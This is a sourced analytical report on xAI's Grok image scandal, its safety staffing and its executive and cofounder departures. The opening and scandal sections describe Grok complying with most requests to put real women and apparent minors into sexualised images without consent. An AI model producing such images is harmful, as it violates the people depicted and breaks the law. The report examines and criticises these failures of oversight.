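X's safety teams had particular reason to worry because images Grok made in reply to users would appear on X. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that the teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that xAI's tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. A source with knowledge of X told Gold that staff had consistently raised concerns about Grok's inappropriate content, both internally and with Musk, the only recipient either account names.

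The warnings were based partly on a technical weakness in how X detected child abuse material. X mostly compared uploads with a database of known illegal images, which will not contain an image that Grok has just made or altered. Catching a new image requires software that can judge its content, or a person who looks at it.

X had few people to build such software. In November 2025, The Information reported that X had laid off half of the engineers who built and ran its systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. Two people with direct knowledge of the cuts said the team had already shrunk to fewer than 20 people, from more than 100 before Musk bought the company. Halving it would have left fewer than ten. The Information linked the cuts to Musk's wish to replace much of X's engineering with Grok, a change he had put two xAI engineers in charge of.

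Sources at both companies also told Gold that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. An X employee who saw the account publish an illegal image had to find the right person at xAI, which two people said was difficult.

Management could have known of the problem without the internal warnings. The worker on the image generator said requests to "undress" people had been common since the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about Grok altering photographs of real women drew more than 27 million views.

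Neither Gold nor Siddiqui and colleagues describe any new restriction introduced before January 2026 in response to the warnings. In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. A source told Gold that, at a meeting with several xAI teams in the weeks before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about the limits on Imagine. xAI and X may have answered some of the concerns privately, but neither company described any such response to reporters.

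The Information had already reported X employees' fears about sexualised images of real people when it covered the scandal in January. This makes hindsight less of a worry here. People tend to remember the warnings that came true, so later accounts can exaggerate how clearly staff foresaw a scandal.

Musk's complaint about restrictions had some basis. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that a company can build software to check whether a picture contains a child and make the model more cautious if it does, but that these checks slow the product down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI had to weigh mistaken refusals against the harm to people who had never agreed to appear in the pictures, and the 90% estimate suggests it was willing to accept very few such refusals.

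### The departures of Stark, Mu and Chen

Around the time of Musk's meeting about Imagine, three safety and model behaviour leads announced on X that they were leaving xAI: Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, head of post-training safety; and Alex Chen, head of model behaviour.

Siddiqui and colleagues date the three resignation announcements to early December 2025, about three weeks before the mass "undressing" of women on X began, so the scandal did not cause the resignations. The announcement dates do not show when each person stopped work, so one or more of them may still have been at xAI when the editing tools reached X. Some later accounts place the exits in February 2026, the same week cofounder Jimmy Ba left, but that cannot be right because Gold wrote about the three posts in early January.

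It is less clear why they left. Mu wrote that it had been a privilege to lead the safety team, listed its milestones as xAI's first official Risk Management Framework, first model cards and first rounds of safety training, and made no complaint. Gold reports that the posts came around the time of a meeting at which Musk objected to restrictions, but quotes none of the three blaming him or the sexual content. Chen's responsibilities may even have included the companions' behaviour.

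Whatever their reasons for leaving, the people xAI lost had jobs directly relevant to the problem that followed. A head of product safety would consider whether a photo editor should be able to undress a stranger, and post-training staff would teach the model to refuse. Ba, who was formally responsible for AI safety, stayed until February.

It is unclear what share of its safety team xAI lost, because reports of the team's size differ. Herald Business, following The Information, put it at about six people in late 2025 and said the team had shrunk since. Siddiqui and colleagues put it at two or three for most of that year. Both could be correct if xAI hired in the autumn, or if the larger number included staff in product safety and post-training. If the six included Stark, Mu and Chen, their departure roughly halved the team.

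### The image scandal of January 2026

On X, a user can tag Grok beneath someone else's photograph and ask it to alter the image, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, many people discovered that it would put the person in a bikini. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that adult performers may have started the trend by asking for pictures of themselves as advertising. Other users soon made the same requests about women who had not consented. Musk reposted bikini images of himself and others, including Bill Gates.

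The nonprofit AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, were among the outside researchers who measured what followed. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, cites a third count, from an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh that Bloomberg reported.

| Who counted | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
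| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 randomly chosen images by Grok | 53% of images of people showed someone in minimal clothing; 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Estimated total of sexualised images | 3 million, of which 23,000 appeared to show children |
| Genevieve Oh | Early January | Requests for suggestive or "nudifying" images | Nearly 6,700 an hour |

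The figures cannot be added together or directly compared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate works out at about 11,400 images an hour, well above Oh's rate, but the two counts covered different days and did not measure exactly the same thing. AI Forensics' 53% includes people who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. Researchers also had to judge ages from appearance, so some apparent children may have been adults, and some apparent adults may have been children. Even so, one sample and two separate estimates point to a very large problem. The lower figure in TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, "more than 1 million", would not change that conclusion.

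Outsiders could only measure what Grok posted in public. Three million images in eleven days would be less than 0.1% of xAI's output at the rate SpaceX later gave investors. It is unknown how many of the pictures users made privately in the Grok app showed real people without their consent.

xAI's first responses were scattered. On 1 January an employee thanked a user for raising the problem and said the team was looking at tighter guardrails. The next day the Grok account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot wrote that in reply to users, so it is poor evidence of what the company had established. On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users.

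The company later restricted image generation to paying accounts, and critics said it was charging for abuse. X then said it would stop users from making images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app after the announcement.

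Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts. His statement about naked images could be true even if the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images of children is correct, because such images need not show nudity. His hacking explanation does not fit the evidence, since most users asked in plain words and Grok complied.

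Downloads of Grok, the metric Musk cared about, rose during the same weeks. The daily average from 1 to 19 January was 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. The app, which had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's store, reached the top ten. Musk boasted about the rankings and wrote that heavy use was slowing Grok down. Some of the new users may have come for Grok's new model or out of curiosity about the news, so the increase does not measure demand for undressing pictures.

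### What the scandal says about release review

xAI issued a new version of its safety framework on 31 December, two days into the period that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined. In it, xAI concentrated on dangers such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and a model that escapes human control. One of its three categories of risky behaviour, "abuse potential", was broad enough to include misuse of an image editor, but the example it gave was vulnerability to jailbreaks. Nobody needed a jailbreak to make these pictures. A model could therefore have passed the tests that xAI emphasised and still undressed strangers on request.

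The way xAI released the tools may also have mattered. It added an existing ability to a social network, a change that a process built around new model releases can easily miss. An image editor carries very different risks in a private app than in the replies beneath a stranger's photograph. In the June 2026 version of its framework, xAI said it may run further evaluations if integrating a model into its systems materially increases risk. This addresses the gap but doesn't commit xAI to the evaluations, and none of the framework's four main risk areas covers sexual images of real people.

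xAI did have a rule against these pictures. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. But the policy governed what users could do, and it gave nobody at xAI a reason to hold back a feature that made breaking the rule easy. Guardrails would have had to enforce it, and Musk had been complaining about those.

*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, by Drew, reported an earlier breach of xAI's own procedures. The Information published it the week California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law. Devin Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid tests on a coding model. The coding model and the image editor raised different dangers, so together the two cases suggest that xAI had weak control over releases as well as a permissive attitude to sexual content.

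### "Safety is a dead org"

*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published by The Verge on 13 February 2026, relied on two unnamed former employees. One, who had left earlier that year, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He claimed that the company had let its safety team go and that little or no safety review remained, apart from basic filters for content such as child sexual abuse material.

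The second man had left before that month's reorganisation. He said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship.

Field does not give either man's job. An engineer could have seen which features xAI released, who left and what Musk wrote in the company-wide chat, where the first man said many release decisions were made. But he might not have known about tests for biological weapons run by another team. The men's accounts are therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than of the exact state of its testing.

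Some of their claims were too strong. "Zero safety" is hard to reconcile with the first man's mention of filters, or with the model cards and weapons safeguards that xAI had published in 2025. "Let go" suggests dismissal, which may be true of other members of the team, but Stark, Mu and Chen announced their own departures. xAI had launched Ani and the "spicy" setting by August 2025, months before the three leaders left, which weakens the first man's claim that the turn to sexual content was partly due to the loss of the safety team.

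Other evidence supports the core of their complaint. Gold's source had said in January that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". This may not be independent confirmation, since unnamed former employees sometimes speak to several reporters. Field noted that the organisation chart Musk published that week included no safety team. However, the chart divided xAI by product, into Grok's main model and voice, coding, Imagine and Macrohard, and safety staff could have worked within any of these. Mu's title suggests that his group had already worked inside post-training before the reorganisation.

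According to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), Musk publicly replied that "everyone's job is safety". This view has some merit, because the engineers who build a feature know its weaknesses and may take less care if they expect a separate department to catch their mistakes. A small safety team without authority can also falsely reassure outsiders.

Some safety work will not get done unless it is somebody's main task. Red teaming takes days, and an engineer with a launch deadline has good reason to postpone it. Someone also has to receive reports from outside the team, and in 2025 X's staff struggled to find that person. Musk's reply did not address the claims about release review or contradict the claim that xAI no longer had a separate safety team.

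### Safety staffing since February 2026

xAI was already recruiting specialists when Musk wrote this. Siddiqui and colleagues reported earlier in February that the company had made a push to enlarge the AI safety team after the scandal. It also advertised other safety jobs, including a manager to deal with law enforcement and an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. More vacancies followed:

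- **Imagine safety engineer:** xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted on 1 June, offered $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus equity in Palo Alto.
- **Quality lead for X's safety work:** xAI's *Quality Program Lead, X Safety* (2026), posted on 24 July, was for a job in Bastrop, Texas.
- **Manager for harmful activity:** xAI's *Program Manager, Harmful Activity* (2026), posted on 18 August, offered $110,000 to $145,000 plus equity.
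- **Child safety analyst:** SpaceXAI wanted a senior analyst to train and refine Grok to enforce its terms of service.

The first of these responds most directly to the scandal, because it assigns an engineer to the safety of the product that failed. The advertisement now refers to "SpaceXSI", a name the company adopted in October, so at least four months after posting it, the company was apparently still trying to fill the job or had more than one to fill.

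The other three vacancies mainly concern rules for users and content. The undated advertisement *Manager, Safety Operations* describes a team of analysts who act on posts that break xAI's terms and train Grok to do the same. It lists "minimizing existential risks" among the purposes of this work, which goes well beyond moderation. Being good at recognising harassment does not equip someone to test whether a model can help a person make a pathogen. None of these four vacancies is for that kind of testing, although xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers.

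xAI may never fill the jobs it advertises. The only later report on numbers, published by Herald Business in June 2026, said the safety team was smaller than the six or so people of late 2025. The team could have shrunk despite hiring if people were leaving faster than xAI could replace them. The company still gives no headcount and names no head of safety in its current framework. Its model cards describe the tests on a model, but not how many people ran them or whether any of those people could have delayed its release.

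SpaceX told investors more about the legal consequences than about the staff. In the risk section of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX warned that "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" could disrupt its AI business, and that it had not finished putting in place the management and controls a larger company needs. It did not distinguish there between safety staff and other employees.

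PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX listing Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among features designed to give less reserved answers. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters reported that, in an earlier draft, SpaceX said it could lose access to some markets because of regulators' inquiries into sexualised images, and that such losses had "occurred in the past".

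Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses by December 2025, partly because of complaints that Grok had made sexualised images. The sum also covers unrelated cases, but if a tenth of it were for the complaints about Grok's images, that share would pay 120 engineers for a year at the top salary in the Imagine safety advertisement.

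## Executives who left xAI and X after the 2025 merger

Devin Kim says he sent his report on Grok to xAI's legal department in August 2025. The department got a new head that month and another by 19 November. xAI also went through two chief financial officers in a year, with a gap of more than two months between them. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned in July 2025, less than four months after xAI took over the social network. None of these people trained or tested Grok, but a safety team relies on managers in such posts to control budgets, receive complaints and answer regulators.

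### Who left and what they said

The Irish Times' *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, has the widest set of interviews, with more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies. MacLellan (2025), in *Linda Yaccarino is just the latest of at least 15 senior leaders*, dates many of the departures from X, and Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Boring Company, xAI Get In-House Legal Overhaul* (2025) reports the lawyers' next jobs. A dash in the table marks information missing from the coverage. Most of the "reported" reasons come from unnamed people.

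| Name | Post | Dates | Stated reason | Reported reason | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda Yaccarino | Chief executive, X | June 2023 to July 2025 | None | Frustration with Musk's unilateral decisions and his criticism over advertising revenue | None named in her farewell |
| Robert Keele | Head of legal, xAI | May 2024 to August 2025 | More time with his two toddlers | — | General counsel, Skydio (drones) |
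| Mike Liberatore | Finance chief, xAI | April to July 2025 | None, but he posted his hours | Clashes with Musk's inner circle | Business finance officer, OpenAI |
| Raghu Rao | Head of commercial legal, xAI | April to about July 2025 | — | — | Director, Oracle's cloud business |
| Lily Lim | Head of legal, xAI | August to about November 2025 | None, but she mentioned her hours | — | — |
| Anthony Armstrong | Finance chief, xAI and X | October 2025 to April 2026 | — | Part of a wave of senior exits | — |
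| Dave Heinzinger | Head of media strategy, X | Left March 2025 | Personal reasons | — | President, Haymaker Group (his former employer) |
| John Stoll | Communications executive, X | Nine months, ending by September 2025 | — | — | His former employer |
| Haofei Wang | Head of product engineering, X | Left March 2025 | — | — | — |
| Brett Weitz | Head of content, talent and brand sales, X | 2023 to June 2025 | — | — | — |
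| Patrick Traughber | Head of consumer product and payments, X | Left by September 2025 | — | — | — |
| Uday Ruddarraju | Head of infrastructure engineering, X and xAI | Left by September 2025 | — | OpenAI recruited him | OpenAI |
| Jake Palmer | Head of physical infrastructure, SpaceXAI | Left late July 2026 | — | Shake-up after faults at data centres | — |

Heinzinger and Wang left in the same month as the merger, so their decisions may predate it. Wang's exit mattered more than one would expect from his title because he reportedly relayed messages between Musk and X's engineers and shielded the engineers from Musk.

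The executives' stated reasons are thin, partly because fear of retribution keeps most people who leave Musk's companies from criticising him, as The Irish Times article notes. Keele came closest to criticism, calling the job a dream but adding that there was "daylight between our worldviews", according to Gizmodo's *What’s Driving the Turnover at Musk’s AI Startup?*. He did not say whether he meant politics, the law or the way Musk ran the company. With his farewell he posted a video of a man in a suit shovelling coal. Observer's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces High Exec Turnover* (2025) reported that Grok made the video when Keele asked what it was like to lead xAI's legal team.

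Yaccarino resigned the day after Grok praised Hitler on X, the network she ran. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press that she gave no reason and wrote that "the best is yet to come" as X entered a new chapter with xAI. The grievances listed in The Irish Times article were older and mostly about advertising, which she had left television to sell for X. The Hitler posts probably didn't make that job easier, but she may have decided to leave before they appeared, since she resigned only a day later.

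### Mike Liberatore's 102 days

xAI hired Liberatore in April 2025, the month after the merger. He had spent eight years at Airbnb, where he was vice president of finance and corporate development. At xAI, according to Verdict, he played a key role in a fundraising drive that included $5 billion of debt, which Morgan Stanley arranged in June. xAI raised another $5 billion by selling shares, nearly half of them to SpaceX. Liberatore also worked on the expansion of the data centres around Memphis. In mid-July he approved the purchase of a right of way for power lines beside an idle power plant in northern Mississippi. He left later that month.

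On LinkedIn he summed up his time as 102 days, with "7 days per week in the office; 120+ hours per week". That is about 17 hours a day and roughly 1,750 hours in total, or ten months of ordinary full-time work. Hardly anyone could keep this up for fourteen weeks, so the figure is probably rough. He also wrote "I love working hard", apparently to rule out the hours as his reason for leaving.

The better-supported explanation for the departures is a dispute over who was running the company. Saeedy and Jin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing* that several executives had left after clashing with two of Musk's closest advisers, Jared Birchall and John Hering. Birchall runs much of Musk's business empire. He and Hering oversaw xAI day to day, while Musk made the final decisions. Some executives objected that there was no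 formal chain of command, and some said they left because the company's financial projections were unrealistic.

Gizmodo pointed out that the Journal did not say which executives it meant. The Irish Times named Liberatore and said he clashed with some of Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and "tough financial targets". Setting staff an impossible target may be no worse than harsh management, but projections tell lenders and investors what to expect, and a finance chief who thinks one is unrealistic has to decide whether to put his name to it. No report says that Liberatore faced that decision, though he had just helped xAI borrow $5 billion.

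Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told the Journal that any suggestion of improper finances was "false and defamatory". Webull's second-hand summary of the story adds that executives had also questioned the role of Musk's family office in managing xAI's cash and accounts, and that Spiro replied that PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the company. That is a reasonable answer about the accounts but a weaker one about the projections, because an audit checks past figures, not forecasts.

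One person told the Financial Times that Musk's loyalists were laying people off and "making decisions on safety that I think are very concerning". The same person described Liberatore as a capitalist who "does stuff the right way". The remarks include no example of a concerning safety decision and no claim that Liberatore objected to one, so they are weak evidence that safety had anything to do with his exit.

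Liberatore started at OpenAI on 16 September, about seven weeks after leaving xAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires xAI's Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk's Firm* (2025) reported that he would oversee billions of dollars of spending on AI infrastructure and report to the finance chief, Sarah Friar. He accepted a lower title at Musk's bitter rival for work much like his in Memphis. The short break and the similar work make it unlikely that he left xAI simply because he was worn out.

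### Anthony Armstrong

xAI filled the post in October with a man Musk already knew well. Anthony Armstrong had been a banker at Morgan Stanley, where he advised Musk on the $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022. In 2025 he was a senior adviser at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, during Musk's time leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), as Observer recounts. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025) called him an ally and said he would run finance at both xAI and X.

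Armstrong knew the people around Musk and had seen how Musk worked, so the lack of a chain of command, which had been a problem for Liberatore, would not have surprised him. His background also made him less independent, and investors might have preferred a finance chief with less reason to please Musk.

Reuters' *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports* (2026) relayed the report of Armstrong's exit on 9 April 2026, about six months after his appointment and two months before SpaceX sold shares to the public.

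### What the merger did to reporting lines

Yaccarino had run X as a separate company, though Hinchliffe and Braun (2025) argued in *Linda Yaccarino brought some advertisers back to X* that Musk had always held the real power there. After March 2025, X belonged to a company whose chief executive was Musk, and she in effect headed a division. Reports on X's later appointments mention no successor to her.

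The two companies then began to share managers. Armstrong took charge of finance at both. James Burnham, previously DOGE's top lawyer, succeeded Lim and was general counsel for both companies. xAI's legal team was preparing to join X's larger one, and at least six of xAI's lawyers left within a few months.

Lim described working "100+/hrs a week". According to Kim, she had heard his findings on bias. She left about two months after xAI dismissed him. Her successor would have had to learn about Kim's report from the files or the remaining lawyers.

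SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 added a layer of managers above the executives who remained. Armstrong now reported to Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief (Wayt, 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*). Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, formally began helping to oversee xAI's operations (Lazarus, 2026, *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts*). Lazarus also reported that SpaceX's longtime general counsel had retired and that the company had named no successor by June.

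### Michael Nicolls and the managers from SpaceX

In April 2026 Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX senior vice president in charge of Starlink, also became president of xAI. Business Insider obtained his memo announcing changes at the company and reported on it in *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. In the memo, he called xAI "clearly behind" its competitors and the training performance of its computers "embarrassingly low", and promised a significant improvement within two months.

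Before this, Musk had at times managed dozens of people directly. Nicolls gave each stage of building Grok a named leader:

- **From SpaceX:** Daniel Dueri took over computing infrastructure, and Matt Monson of Starlink took over data, including the AI tutors.
- **From Cursor:** Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsburg became heads of product, responsible for Grok's main model, its voice and Imagine.
- **Other model teams:** Devendra Chaplot, who had joined the previous month, took the first stage of training, and Aditya Gupta took post-training.

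Engineers from Tesla and SpaceX also came to the Palo Alto office to help, though Business Insider names nobody from Tesla among the new leaders. Having a clear list of managers addresses part of the complaint executives made in 2025. None of the posts Business Insider describes was for safety. Gupta presumably inherited what remained of Norman Mu's safety work within post-training.

Nicolls kept his old job and was still Starlink's chief in November 2026, according to *SpaceX Loses Key Starlink Executive After Decade-Long Stint* (Sen, 2026). Starlink earned about 85% of SpaceX's operating income in the third quarter, so the person best placed to delay a Grok release also ran the company's main source of profit.

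Senior staff continued to leave under the new arrangement. Jake Palmer, whom Nicolls's memo had named as head of physical infrastructure, left in late July along with two other data-centre leaders, Zach Wells and Pablo Mendoza. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus*, relaying The Information, reported that SpaceX had replaced several of the team's leaders after civil engineering and reliability problems in Tennessee and Mississippi. xAI had built some sites so quickly that they ran for months without backup cooling or power. The replacements included Wesley Salandro, who had overseen production of the Falcon and Dragon rockets, and Logan McConnell, from the Starbase launch site. It is unclear whether Palmer resigned or SpaceX forced him out.

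In November 2026 Nicolls broke up the 60-person team that developed Imagine, and some of its members lost their jobs, according to the New York Times report that IBTimes UK summarised. The product may well continue, but the company had been advertising since June for an engineer to work on Imagine's safety, and nobody has reported which team that person would now join.

### Turnover at OpenAI and Anthropic

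xAI's rivals lose senior people too. Fortune (2024) described executive turnover at OpenAI as high in September 2024, the week that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned. That was six months before xAI bought X, so it shows that a leading AI company can have such a spell without a merger or Musk.

Friar was OpenAI's finance chief when Fortune published that article, and she still was a year later, when Liberatore joined her staff. In the same twelve months, xAI hired a finance chief, who then left. This is only one post at one company, and OpenAI may have been less stable in other posts.

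Several people who left xAI joined rival AI companies. Ruddarraju and another infrastructure engineer, Michael Dalton, went to OpenAI, as did Brent Mayo in 2026, while Liz Balke went to Anthropic. Other AI companies were losing staff too. Gizmodo cites a June 2025 report that Meta kept fewer of its staff than Anthropic did, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also losing engineers to Anthropic. The report concerns engineers, so it is weak evidence about executives, but it suggests that xAI was recruiting in a market where most companies struggled to keep people.

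### Merger, conflict or exhaustion

Some of the turnover looks ordinary. Merged companies rarely need two legal departments, and Estrada (2025) placed Liberatore's exit within a wider rise in turnover among finance chiefs. X had also been losing leaders before the merger, including its head of operations and its head of global affairs in 2024. MacLellan's list of fifteen people who left Musk's businesses in little more than a year includes seven from X and seven from Tesla, which had not merged with another company. Tesla is far larger, however, so seven departures were a heavier loss for X.

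The merger is a poor explanation for Liberatore's exit, because xAI hired him after the merger and left his job empty for more than two months after he left. Conflict over control fits his case best. Two newspapers reported such a conflict, citing people with knowledge of the disputes, and he took another job, so he did not leave simply to rest. Yaccarino reportedly complained about Musk's unilateral decisions, which also suggests a conflict over control, though the sourcing is thinner.

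The lawyers' own words support exhaustion better than any other reason for leaving. Keele wrote that he did not see his children enough, and Lim counted her hours in public while praising Musk. But exhaustion is hard to separate from other causes. A lawyer may put up with hundred-hour weeks for an owner whose judgement she trusts and find them unbearable once she doubts it. Keele also mentioned "daylight" between his views and Musk's.

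The SpaceX purchase is the most likely explanation for Armstrong's departure. He had gone from running finance for two companies to working under another finance chief, Johnsen, shortly before a share sale that Johnsen would lead.

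## The exit of all eleven cofounders and the losses that followed

By the time Armstrong left the finance job in April 2026, all eleven of Musk's cofounders had left xAI. Kyle Kosic left in 2024, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin in 2025, and the other eight between 20 January and 27 March 2026. By May, more than 50 researchers and engineers had also left. In the autumn, the company ended its companions project and broke up the team behind Imagine.

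### The eleven cofounders

Most of the roles and later jobs below come from Observer and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Pohlen's date comes from *xAI*, a dated list of headlines from the Chinese outlet DoNews. A dash marks information missing from the coverage.

| Cofounder | Role at xAI | Left | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
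| Kyle Kosic | Head of engineering infrastructure | April 2024 | None | OpenAI, then Project Prometheus |
| Christian Szegedy | Research scientist | Late February 2025 | — | Chief scientist at Morph Labs, then founder of Math Inc. |
| Igor Babuschkin | Head of engineering | August 2025 | To support AI safety research and invest in startups | Babuschkin Ventures, then River AI |
| Greg Yang | Researcher | 20 January 2026 | Lyme disease | Informal adviser to xAI |
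| Tony Wu | Head of reasoning | 9 February 2026 | "Time for my next chapter" | — |
| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 | To "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" | — |
| Toby Pohlen | Head of Macrohard | About 27 February 2026 | — | — |
| Zihang Dai | — | Mid-March 2026 | — | Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang | Head of image generation | 12 March 2026 | — | Chief executive of Epochal |
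| Manuel Kroiss | Head of pre-training | Late March 2026 | — | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Technical programme manager, reporting to Musk | 27 March 2026 | — | — |

Reports that half of xAI's twelve cofounders had left by mid-February counted Musk among the twelve. Geo News' *Elon Musk lost every xAI cofounder* reported that all eleven others left within three months, but only the last eight did.

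Kosic left quietly, and the press did not notice for two months. Mathews (2024) found in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* that xAI had featured him prominently in a slide deck for investors. He left about a month before the company announced that it had raised $6 billion. Mathews does not say whether xAI told those investors that he had left. SOC Investment Group's complaint about SpaceX's prospectus raised a similar issue two years later.

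Eight of the eleven cofounders were still at xAI at the start of 2026, nearly three years after it began, so the founding team had been fairly stable until then. The image scandal, the sale to SpaceX and a reorganisation by Musk then followed one another within about six weeks, so it is hard to tell which mattered most to the people who left.

### Greg Yang's illness

Yang spent nearly six years as a researcher at Microsoft before joining xAI. Business Insider's *xAI cofounder is taking a step back* retells the account of his illness that he posted on X. He fell ill in early 2025 and, weeks after he thought he had recovered, still had less energy and creativity than before. Exercise and certain foods began to exhaust him for days, and one week he slept 12 hours a day without feeling better. After several rounds of tests, his doctor diagnosed Lyme disease, which surprised him because he could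 not remember a tick bite.

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people usually catch from ticks, so long hours cannot have given it to Yang. He guessed that he had probably caught it long before and had no noticeable symptoms "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system".

Yang felt lucky to have found his Lyme disease fairly early and wanted to fix it "so I can push myself even harder when I rebound". Musk told him to get well soon and added, "Maybe Grok will find a cure!" Yang stayed on as an informal adviser, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026).

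Senior people at other AI companies have also left or stepped back because of illness. The Next Web mentions Yang alongside the researcher Lilian Weng, who left a job for health reasons, and Fidji Simo, who stepped back from a top role at OpenAI when a chronic illness flared up. Yang's illness is therefore poor evidence that xAI was harder on its staff than its rivals were. His post is more useful as evidence of how a founder saw the hours, since he believed they had damaged his health and intended to go back to them.

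### Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba

Wu announced his departure late on 9 February, and Ba announced his a day later. Both thanked Musk, and neither said why he was resigning (Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas, 2026, *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus*, Reuters).

Wu had come from Google and reported directly to Musk. He led the work on reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. His post gave no clear reason for leaving, but he wrote that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* suggested this might mean he wanted to work somewhere smaller.

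xAI had only recently stopped Grok from making nude pictures of real people, but The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) thought the scandal probably had nothing to do with Wu's exit. Its evidence was the warmth of the post, in which he recalled "all those battles we have fought together". A warm farewell does not rule out a private disagreement, but there is no evidence of one over the images.

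Ba's post was more about the future than about xAI. He wrote that the company's mission was to move humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. He expected "recursive self-improvement loops", in which AI systems improve themselves, to start running within twelve months. He said that he needed "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", meaning that he wanted to rethink his direction. In machine learning, a gradient is used to work out which way to adjust a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Ba co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used method for making those adjustments.

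Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas relayed a more concrete explanation from the Financial Times, which reported that Ba resigned after tensions within the technical team over demands to improve the models' performance, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this. The account fits what is known of Musk's mood that winter, but Ba might have thought the demands unrealistic, or Musk might have blamed him for missing them.

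Ba's forecast is awkward because he was in charge of safety and was leaving. If AI systems were about to start improving themselves, xAI would soon need its tests for loss of control more than ever. Kim alleges that Ba thought little of safety work. If that is true, the company may have lost less than his title suggests, but it still needed someone in charge of safety.

### Musk's explanations

Musk offered three explanations in about a month, the first of which was speed. At a staff meeting in February, he presented xAI's reorganisation into four product areas. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader." He published a 45-minute recording of the meeting and wrote on X that the reorganisation had meant parting with some people.

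Musk also told staff that some people were "better suited for the early stages of a company", according to a New York Times report repeated in Geo News' *Elon Musk explains reason behind recent xAI exits*. On 12 March, he posted that xAI "was not built right first time around".

The reorganisation cannot explain most of the exits, because Musk gave important jobs in it to people who soon left. Of the five cofounders who remained after Ba resigned, Pohlen was in charge of Macrohard, one of the four new areas, and Zhang and Kroiss were helping to lead the reorganisation itself. Pohlen left about two weeks later, and the other two were gone by the end of March. Musk may have quickly decided that he had chosen the wrong people, but in that case he had not planned their exits.

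The evidence better supports the idea that some people prefer the early stages of a company. Leaving aside Yang's advisory role, six of the eleven have a known next job, and five of those six founded companies. Only Kosic went straight to a rival laboratory. Wu praised small teams in his farewell. This helps Musk's case less than it might seem to, because it suggests the founders chose to leave, whereas he had presented the exits partly as his own decision. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* quotes TechCrunch's view that his comments "seem designed to control the narrative".

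The claim that xAI "was not built right" is the most believable of the three, because it went against Musk's interests. The Next Web's article on the eleven exits reports that he also acknowledged that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Tesla shareholders were already suing him over the $2 billion that Tesla had put into xAI in January, so their lawyers could quote both admissions against him.

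Musk's admission does not show that the cofounders built xAI badly, because he was chief executive throughout, had the final say on important decisions and set some of the deadlines himself. The admission also contradicts his earlier remark, since people who are good at the early stages of a company should have built it well.

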